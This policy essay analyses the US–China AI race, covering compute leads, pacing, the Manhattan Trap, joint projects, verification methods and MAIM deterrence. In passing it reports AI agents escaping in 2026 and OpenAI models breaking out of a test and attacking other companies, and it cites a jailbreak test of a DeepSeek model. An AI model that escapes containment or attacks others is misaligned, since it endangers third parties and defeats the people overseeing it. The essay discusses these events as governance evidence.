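Most safety rules that legislators have debated would cost far less than pacing. Scott Alexander estimated their cost in a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. That year's bills, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly required large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities, report serious dangers and protect whistleblowers.

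Alexander assumed that a company would spend $25 million on testing its models, based on the budgets of two non-profits that do similar work, about $5 million and $15 million a year. He expected the next generation of models to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the total closer to 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for the demands he expected next, such as outside audits. A tenfold compute advantage would then become a 9.8-fold one. At 3.25 months per doubling, that is a loss of about three days.

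The estimate is rough, but even if the true loss were ten times larger, it would be only about a month. That conclusion would not hold for rules that deliberately slow development, which Alexander was not writing about. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes would shrink the lead much more than spending on tests would. Alexander also pointed out that some safety rules could lengthen the lead, because the security used to contain a dangerous model also protects it from spies.

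### Is the compute advantage safe to rely on?

Parrack goes further than Alexander and argues that the United States can pace itself without falling behind, because its real advantage is several years' worth of compute, not a few months of research. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good AI, because some experiments have to wait for others. The American laboratory could then give up about 70 per cent of its research compute and still keep pace with the Chinese one.

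Parrack notes that if China put half its compute into research, one American project could match that amount and leave America with about 17 times as much compute as China for everything else, or 15 times as much if three companies each matched it. America could use the remainder for safety, security or running more AI. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, America could run far more copies, including for defence.

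Pacing might also slow a company down less than it appears to. Parrack points out that OpenAI's setbacks in 2026 had already delayed it by weeks or months, so a steadier company might not finish much later. It would also have more time to protect its models from theft, which could quickly erase its lead.

Parrack considers three ways the American advantage might fail. One is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies stay divided. If the US has nine times as much compute as China, any American company with more than a ninth of the US total would still have more than all of China. But it would need at least 39 per cent of the US total to have an advantage of 3.5 to one. Pooling would therefore weaken the argument considerably, but might not reverse it. China would also have to take chips away from its other companies and their customers.

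Failure of the export controls would be more serious. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If the United States freely sold China advanced chips, it would add only about twice as much. By the same rule of 3.25 months for each doubling, a twofold advantage gives a lead of only about three months, so selling the chips could shrink the lead more than a substantial slowdown would. An Anthropic executive told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Chinese chipmakers could also improve faster than expected, though Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026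 and 2 per cent in 2027.

The third danger is that Americans might misjudge their lead. If the government planned for a seven-month lead when the true figure was four, the country could fall behind without noticing, especially if China kept its best models secret. The American compute advantage offers some protection, because a laboratory that has slowed down still has its chips and can speed up again. At 1.9 times China's research speed, it would recover a three-month deficit in a little over three months. But this assumes that the country in front gets no extra speed from its better AI. If AI is doing most of the research by then, a small deficit could grow before the slower country reacts, so planning around the low end of the estimates would be prudent.

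### What is a lead worth?

Whether these risks are acceptable depends on what a country gains from being ahead. Aschenbrenner gave the most extreme answer in 2024, comparing superintelligence to nuclear weapons and writing that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If he is right, even a small risk of losing the lead is very serious.

Anthropic makes a broader case that doesn't depend on one decisive invention. It wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove that limit. A government with the best models would also get new military abilities first. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party could have used it to find weaknesses in American infrastructure.

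Anthropic also argues that a large lead makes people more careful. When rivals are level, companies feel pressure to release models early and governments hesitate to regulate, whereas a leader can take more time. This is consistent with the race models, in which close contests are often the most dangerous. As evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In one government test that used a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These findings are good evidence about misuse but weaker evidence about loss of control, and several of the agents that escaped in 2026 were American.

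The argument about care works only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead. Anthropic says "race" is a misleading word for the contest because there is no finish line. If so, losing a few months is a disadvantage to weigh against others rather than a final defeat.

Countries can also lead in ways other than having the most advanced model. Bauschard points out that a better model doesn't produce military power by itself, since AI-driven drones also need minerals, factories and trained soldiers. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China seems to be competing mainly for reach, by giving away models that are good enough for many purposes. Slowing American frontier development would not directly help China compete for reach, though it would give American customers less reason to pay for a better model.

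### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's case for racing to build superintelligence undermine his conclusion. These assumptions are that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. The paper accepts them for the sake of argument and tries to show that they make the race dangerous in three ways.

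1. Rivals may start a war. A technology that could cancel another country's nuclear deterrent threatens its survival, so China or Russia might attack American data centres before the project was finished. If the project's secrets leaked, rivals could keep up. If they didn't leak, rivals would have more reason to attack.
2. The developer may lose control. An AI able to defeat every army would also be a mortal danger to the country that built it. To gain such an advantage before others caught up, it would have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to learn how to control it.
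3. The winner may lose its own political order. Whoever controlled the system, perhaps one company or agency, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well. A secret, hurried project would make that person or group harder to hold to account, although the race was meant to protect democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Holding back then has the higher expected score if a country thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same, so monitoring would not need to be perfect.

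But the result depends heavily on scoring being left behind at 0, which makes it hardly worse than racing together. If it scored −70 and the other numbers stayed the same, a country would need to be about 90 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too. Someone who believes the winner would gain a decisive military advantage may well think that being at an enemy's mercy is that bad. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a race risks war and loss of control, so racing together should also score far below 1. Both arguments are reasonable, and the paper doesn't estimate the probabilities needed to decide between them.

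Another of their examples shows the same difficulty. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance it will lose control. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would decide otherwise only if the risks of war and tyranny raised the total danger of building above 20 per cent, or if an agreement lowered the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent.

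### What if progress is gradual?

Katzke and Futerman say that their argument depends on AI causing a sudden jump in military power. If AI improves gradually and spreads through economies as electricity did, other countries can roughly keep up, and the first developer gets no decisive advantage. The reason to race then mostly disappears, and so does much of the danger, because rivals have less cause to attack and developers have more time to find faults in each system before building the next.

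The Manhattan Trap is therefore a strong objection to Aschenbrenner but a much weaker one to someone who wants an ordinary technological lead. Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States can pursue a general advantage without racing to superintelligence. If AI advances gradually, Anthropic's case for a lead still holds, but so does the case for slowing down, because a country that falls a few months behind can recover.

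The hardest case is in between, where no single step is decisive but the lead keeps growing. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely because rivals would anticipate it and ideas spread across borders. But chips don't spread as easily. If Parrack is right that American laboratories can do research 1.9 times as fast, a year at full speed would add nearly 11 months to their lead. After several such years, China might face something close to the decisive disadvantage Aschenbrenner describes.

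China would also have plenty of time to see this happening. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI. As the American lead grew, Chinese leaders could conclude that they were running out of time to act, so the danger of war can remain even when progress is gradual. Amodei's plan carries the same danger, because it would use chip controls to widen the American lead and make room for slowing down.

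## Which precautions make sense under each expectation?

Tighter chip controls make sense if China will race whatever the United States does, but they may give China a reason to race if it would otherwise have held back. Many other precautions also depend on how the other side will behave. Openness and joint projects work best among developers who welcome each other's success, while inspections and threats are meant for those who don't.

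### Openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argued that the value of openness depends on what developers share.

| What developers share | If they cooperate | If they are rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and known risks | Everyone's AI becomes safer | Still useful, since one developer's disaster can harm all |
| Aims and governance | Builds trust | May ease the pressure to cut corners, if rivals believe it |
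| Capabilities and forecasts | Helps society prepare | May intensify a close race |
| Designs and code | Speeds research and spreads its benefits | Brings more developers to the frontier, so the leader can't pause |

His main worry was about designs and code. If everyone has the same methods, developers differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them end up close to the front. Suppose making an AI safe takes six months of work after the AI is otherwise finished. A developer with a one-year lead can do that work and stay in front, but one with a two-month lead can't. The more developers near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safeguards.

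Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later, which Ilya Sutskever had proposed at OpenAI the year before. Early openness costs little, because most of what developers publish years in advance would have spread anyway. But people favour openness partly because it promises to share the benefits of AI, and a company that can stop publishing whenever it likes hasn't really promised anything. (In Gan's model openness does slow the race, but only if companies publish everything at once.)

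Sharing safety methods makes sense under either expectation. Bostrom suggested that outsiders may help more with safety than with capability, because developers get constant feedback on what their AI can do but much less on whether it is safe. Developers can therefore fool themselves more easily about safety. The main reason to limit sharing is that some safety research also reveals how to build a stronger model.

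In August 2026 the Institute for Progress proposed a form of openness meant for a competitive industry. AI companies would publish how much of their own research AI carries out, how often people check that work, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. They could keep recent breakthroughs private. The institute argues that leading companies in both countries already know most of the general technical trends, so publishing them would mainly inform governments and the public. This argument seems right for general trends but less convincing for a detailed account of how one company divides its compute, which could show a rival what is worth copying.

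### Voluntary standards

Developers who want to be careful still have to agree on what that involves. A shared standard can settle this, and once everyone expects the others to follow it, nobody gains by ignoring it. American and Chinese companies signed the same safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to write voluntary guidelines for AI that automates AI research. The guidelines would cover how much risk is acceptable, how closely people should supervise the work, and what a company should do when it crosses a threshold. The institute thinks the main benefit would be planning for a sudden jump in capability before it happens.

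Standards are much less effective when following them would make a company lose its lead. For example, Anthropic voluntarily promised to stop if its models became too dangerous, but later withdrew that promise for cases in which a rival was close behind.

### A shared project

A more ambitious idea is to replace the race with a single developer, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives an unusually concrete design, presented as work in progress. The design is based on Intelsat, an organisation through which countries jointly built a satellite communications network. Intelsat's members invested, earned a return and had votes roughly in proportion to their stakes.

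The AI project would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making chips. It would work as follows:

- **Funding:** The United States would buy 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. The project would sell 23 per cent in stages to other investors, to pay for successive training runs, and reserve 10 per cent for countries that follow its rules.
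- **Governance:** Votes would follow shares, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five others.
- **Development:** The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be.
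- **Control:** Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut them down, and nobody could decrypt a finished model unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

The project would stay ahead partly through the size of its training runs. Under the previous section's rule of 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of compute, a three- to tenfold increase would add about 5 to 11 months. Members would also ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries that stopped such training would get cheap access to the AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members.

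The lead is meant to let the project slow down at dangerous moments, but building it would first make AI arrive sooner. Forethought accepts this because it values being able to stop and start more than a later arrival. That is reasonable if the members do slow down later, but they may be reluctant to, since they would want a return on the enormous training runs they had paid for.

Concentrated power is a more serious objection. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military power without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. The shut-down switches and divided keys are meant to stop the United States from taking that power. They might not be enough, because a government with troops around half the data centres could try to disconnect the switches. The project could also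 be slow and bureaucratic, and each extra member would give spies another way in.

China would not be a founder, though the project would encourage it to join. The design leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, although Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. If China still refused, the project would be an American-led bloc racing against China with more money. The Soviet Union didn't join Intelsat and built a rival network, Intersputnik, with other socialist countries. The Baruch Plan for nuclear energy had already failed because neither superpower would take the first risk.

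A joint project can't end a race between enemies by itself. Ending the race also requires an agreement that nobody will build advanced AI outside the project, and that agreement is as hard to reach and enforce as any other common rule.

### Shared ownership

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes keeping AI development in companies owned by individuals, pension funds and governments around the world, including governments that are rivals of the host country. The host could still regulate the companies and block dangerous products, but it would promise not to seize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make that promise more believable, companies could put some data centres abroad or design data centres to shut down unless enough foreign governments kept sending coded approval.

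In the two-laboratory example, the pressure to hurry might be reduced if the laboratories owned part of each other. First place was worth 10 points and second place 2. If each laboratory owns a quarter of the other, first place is worth 8 points (three quarters of 10 plus a quarter of 2) and second place is worth 4. Hurrying against a careful rival then brings 6 points, the same as taking care, so a laboratory gains nothing by being the first to hurry. If each owned only 10 per cent of the other, hurrying would still bring more points than taking care, but the advantage would be smaller than with no shared ownership. Both laboratories can also still get stuck hurrying if each expects the other to hurry.

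Shares spread money much better than they spread power, so if the 10 points stand for military security, a dividend won't compensate the loser. Bostrom concedes that foreign shareholdings are far from enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects today. He thinks they might reduce the urgency or scale of those projects, and could matter more if everyone came to believe that racing was extremely dangerous.

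He also argues that wide ownership is fairer than a national project. His comparison uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, while global share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and the richest 1 per cent already own almost half of the world's wealth, but wide ownership would at least let foreigners take part.

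Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 brought the industry closer to this model by letting outsiders share in the profits, but the co-founders can still outvote them on most questions. Bostrom wants both profits and votes to be widely spread, although he would allow classes of shares with extra votes.

The proposal is quicker to set up than a treaty organisation because it uses existing companies and property law. But in its most realistic form, with several companies, it leaves them racing each other. Bostrom also expects that near the end AI will change too fast for ordinary regulation, so officials might have to work inside the companies. Investors would then have more reason to fear a government takeover, which the proposal is supposed to prevent.

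### Binding rules and verification

A common rule can deter laboratories from hurrying by penalizing those that do. In the original two-laboratory example, hurrying gains a laboratory 1 point against a careful rival and 2 points against a hurrying one. Care is therefore the better choice against either rival if the expected penalty for hurrying is more than 2 points. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of violations, a penalty slightly above 2.5 points is enough. If they catch only a quarter, the penalty must exceed 8 points, which is the entire extra value of coming first.

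Courts can impose such penalties within one country, and the Institute for Progress thinks a purely domestic rule may already be enforceable. But no court could impose them on both the United States and China. If one country cheats, the main penalty is that the other stops cooperating, which deters cheating only if the other country finds out in time.

The institute proposes a narrow rule for pacing. Governments would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and compute to safety research, defences or customer products. That costs much less than a pause, but it is harder to check, because inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as whether they are running. The institute describes four methods:

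- Meters in a data centre record signals such as power use, which can indicate whether the chips are training a model or serving customers.
- Secure hardware inside the chips proves how someone has used them without revealing the data.
- Inspectors re-run a small sample of a data centre's declared work and check that the results match.
- A trusted AI system examines confidential records, reports only whether the other side kept the agreement, and then erases its memory.

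Inspectors can catch cheating by re-running only a small sample of jobs. If they re-run a random 1 per cent and a cheater has disguised 100 forbidden jobs, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 500 forbidden jobs, the chance is more than 99 per cent.

But sampling can't reveal undeclared data centres. Intelligence agencies would have to search for them using satellite images, heat sensors and records of chip sales. The search would also get harder over time. The institute reports that training may be becoming at least ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a forbidden model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in two years, which would be much easier to hide.

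None of the four methods is ready. The institute counts barely 50 people in the world working on them, and calls that count optimistic. It recommends a joint government and industry programme that includes a contest. Each team would run a small cluster of chips under a mock agreement, and could win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. This would test the methods better than an ordinary demonstration, because the teams would look for weaknesses as a real cheater would.

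Verification is useful between well-meaning developers as well, since it can correct a mistaken belief that the other side is reckless.

### Security against theft

A leader that slows down loses much of the benefit if a rival can steal its best model and carry on from there. According to the Institute for Progress, AI companies can't yet stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. It cites a RAND estimate that a small, highly secure data centre would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a full-scale version $277 million to $345 million. Either would be a small expense for companies that spend billions of dollars on training.

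The same protection also helps contain a model that tries to escape, so it would be worth having even if no one tried to steal the model. Its main drawback is secrecy. Measures that keep out spies can also keep out inspectors and independent researchers, and a rival may see a closed project as a secret bid for dominance.

### Sharing benefits so that rivals leave the race

If a country races because it fears being left with nothing, the leader can offer it something for dropping out. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, explains why money, which seems the simplest offer, may fail. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop paying once it is too far ahead for anyone to catch. If it pays everything at once, the other country can take the money and keep racing. Both sides can foresee these problems, so they may never make a deal.

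Sharing technology can solve the problem. The country that is behind gives up the most dangerous work, and in return the leader keeps sharing its other discoveries. Those discoveries keep the lagging country close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its word. In the model, the bargain can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

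In Stafford and Trager's model, when coming first is very valuable, a deal is possible only if the gap between the leader and the country behind it is neither too small nor too large. A country that is far behind can't threaten to rejoin the race, so the leader has no need to share anything with it. The Institute for Progress wants to extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years, partly to gain influence in negotiations. If the model is right, a lead that large could make this kind of deal impossible.

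The idea of helping rivals that agree to leave the AI race comes from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives countries help with civilian nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons and only nine have, though alliances also help explain this. AI is much harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts. A better method for training a medical model may also improve a military one, so the leader could end up helping a rival that never intended to leave the race.

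### Deterrence

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterring a race with the threat of sabotage, an idea it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin by secretly spoiling its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain by trying to get far ahead.

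The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. That threat was to retaliate after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A government must therefore judge correctly how close the rival is, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) identifies this as the plan's main weakness. Chips and data centres are visible from outside, but a less visible new method may matter more, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 apparently surprised American officials. Progress could also be too fast, or spread over too many laboratories, to follow.

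Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 10 out of 200 suspicious projects are real bids, and analysts flag 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. They will flag 9 real bids and 19 harmless projects, so about two thirds of their alarms will be false. If they raise the alarm less often to avoid this, they will miss more real bids.

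Fear of sabotage can also cause an attack, because a country that expects its rival to strike soon may strike first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that protection against hackers and saboteurs could make matters worse by leaving missiles as the only threat. The paper still argues that deterrence has some value, because it slows both sides down while a race speeds them up. According to the paper, deterrence probably couldn't stop AI progress permanently, and it would matter most if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close.

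MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points to another assumption, that there is a stage of development which outsiders can detect and at which stopping the project would prevent AI smarter than humans. If the last steps need little compute, there may be no such stage.

The best defence of the plan is that governments might resort to sabotage anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would let a rival gain a permanent advantage without acting, so it is better to adopt measures that make sabotage less dangerous, such as agreed steps of escalation, better monitoring and data centres far from cities. This is a good reason to prepare for a crisis, but a weaker reason to threaten a country that has shown no sign of seeking dominance.

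Some RAND researchers would rather make a sudden AI advance less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand a crisis. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war. These ideas partly conflict with MAIM, which works only if each side can disable the other's projects. A resilient AI industry gives a country less reason to panic, but it also makes the country's projects harder for rivals to disable.

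### Measures that help either way

Cheaper alignment methods are probably the clearest example of a precaution that makes sense under both expectations. Careful developers would gladly use them, and rivals would have less to gain by skipping them. Either group might still respond by building something riskier.

Outside evaluators can find honest mistakes in a cooperative world and provide evidence that rivals will believe in a competitive one. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, place some of those staff inside AI companies, and report directly to senior officials. Evaluators are much less useful if a company can decide what they see or publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's findings.

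Rules for reporting incidents also help in both cases, because partners can learn from each other's accidents and rivals are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Existing laws leave gaps. According to the institute, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken out of a test and attacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical incidents to the government within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally.

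Better defences against misuse are worth having whoever builds the AI. The institute expected Chinese organisations to be able to use a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026, and it estimates AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. It recommends using AI to repair widely used software before attackers find the faults, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and spending $80 million a year on early detection of new diseases.

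*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives even a selfish government a reason to invest in such defences. Jackson argues that countries also compete over a longer period to gain the most from AI, net of the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. In some of his scenarios, a country that loses the race to advanced AI later pulls ahead because it copes better with that harm. The scenarios are hypothetical, but they show how safety could be an advantage if the competition continues after the first country succeeds.

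The institute chose its 23 recommendations partly because they would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turned out not to be dangerous. Their value can still depend on whether China is a partner or a rival. Seven would extend the American lead, several by denying China chips, chipmaking equipment or access to American models. These make sense against a committed rival, but could make it harder to reach an agreement with a country that was willing to hold back.

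### The cost of guessing wrong

A country that trusts a rival enough to publish its best designs or pause alone may let a less careful country overtake it. But if it treats a possible partner as an enemy, the secrecy, trade restrictions and threats it uses to win a race may persuade that partner to start one.

How much a country needs to trust its rival before holding back depends on which mistake would be worse. In the example from *The Manhattan Trap*, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a country that races alone gets 2. Suppose a country loses A by holding back when the other races, and B by racing when the other would have held back. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the other will hold back is greater than A/(A + B).

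| If a country holds back and its rival races | A | B | Chance of a partner needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hardly worse off (0 points) | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| It faces disaster (−70 points) | 71 | 8 | 90% |
| Inspectors warn it in time to limit the damage (−5 points) | 6 | 8 | 43% |

The −5 is only an illustration, but it shows how verification and a modest lead can let two countries hold back together with much less trust. With these precautions, a country suffers less harm if it misjudges the other, even though the other is no friendlier.

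The two mistakes also differ in how easily a government can discover them. If it treats a partner as an enemy, the partner will probably respond with secrecy and a faster programme, which will look like proof that the suspicion was right. The United States could correct its belief in a missile gap only because satellites gave it evidence that didn't depend on Soviet behaviour. Misplaced trust is easier to discover if there are inspections, but without them it can last for a long time. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons for about 17 years before a defector revealed the scale of its programme.

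It also matters whether a government can change course later. A government that keeps a design secret now can still publish it next year, but it can't take back a published design or advanced chips it has sold. A ban on chip sales is easier to reverse, though by then it will have given China more reason to build its own chip industry. Bombing a data centre is the hardest to undo, so it should require much stronger evidence than delaying a chip shipment.

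Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because some precautions take years to prepare. If governments don't develop ways to verify compliance with an agreement until they are sure their rivals want one, they may have nothing ready when an agreement becomes possible.
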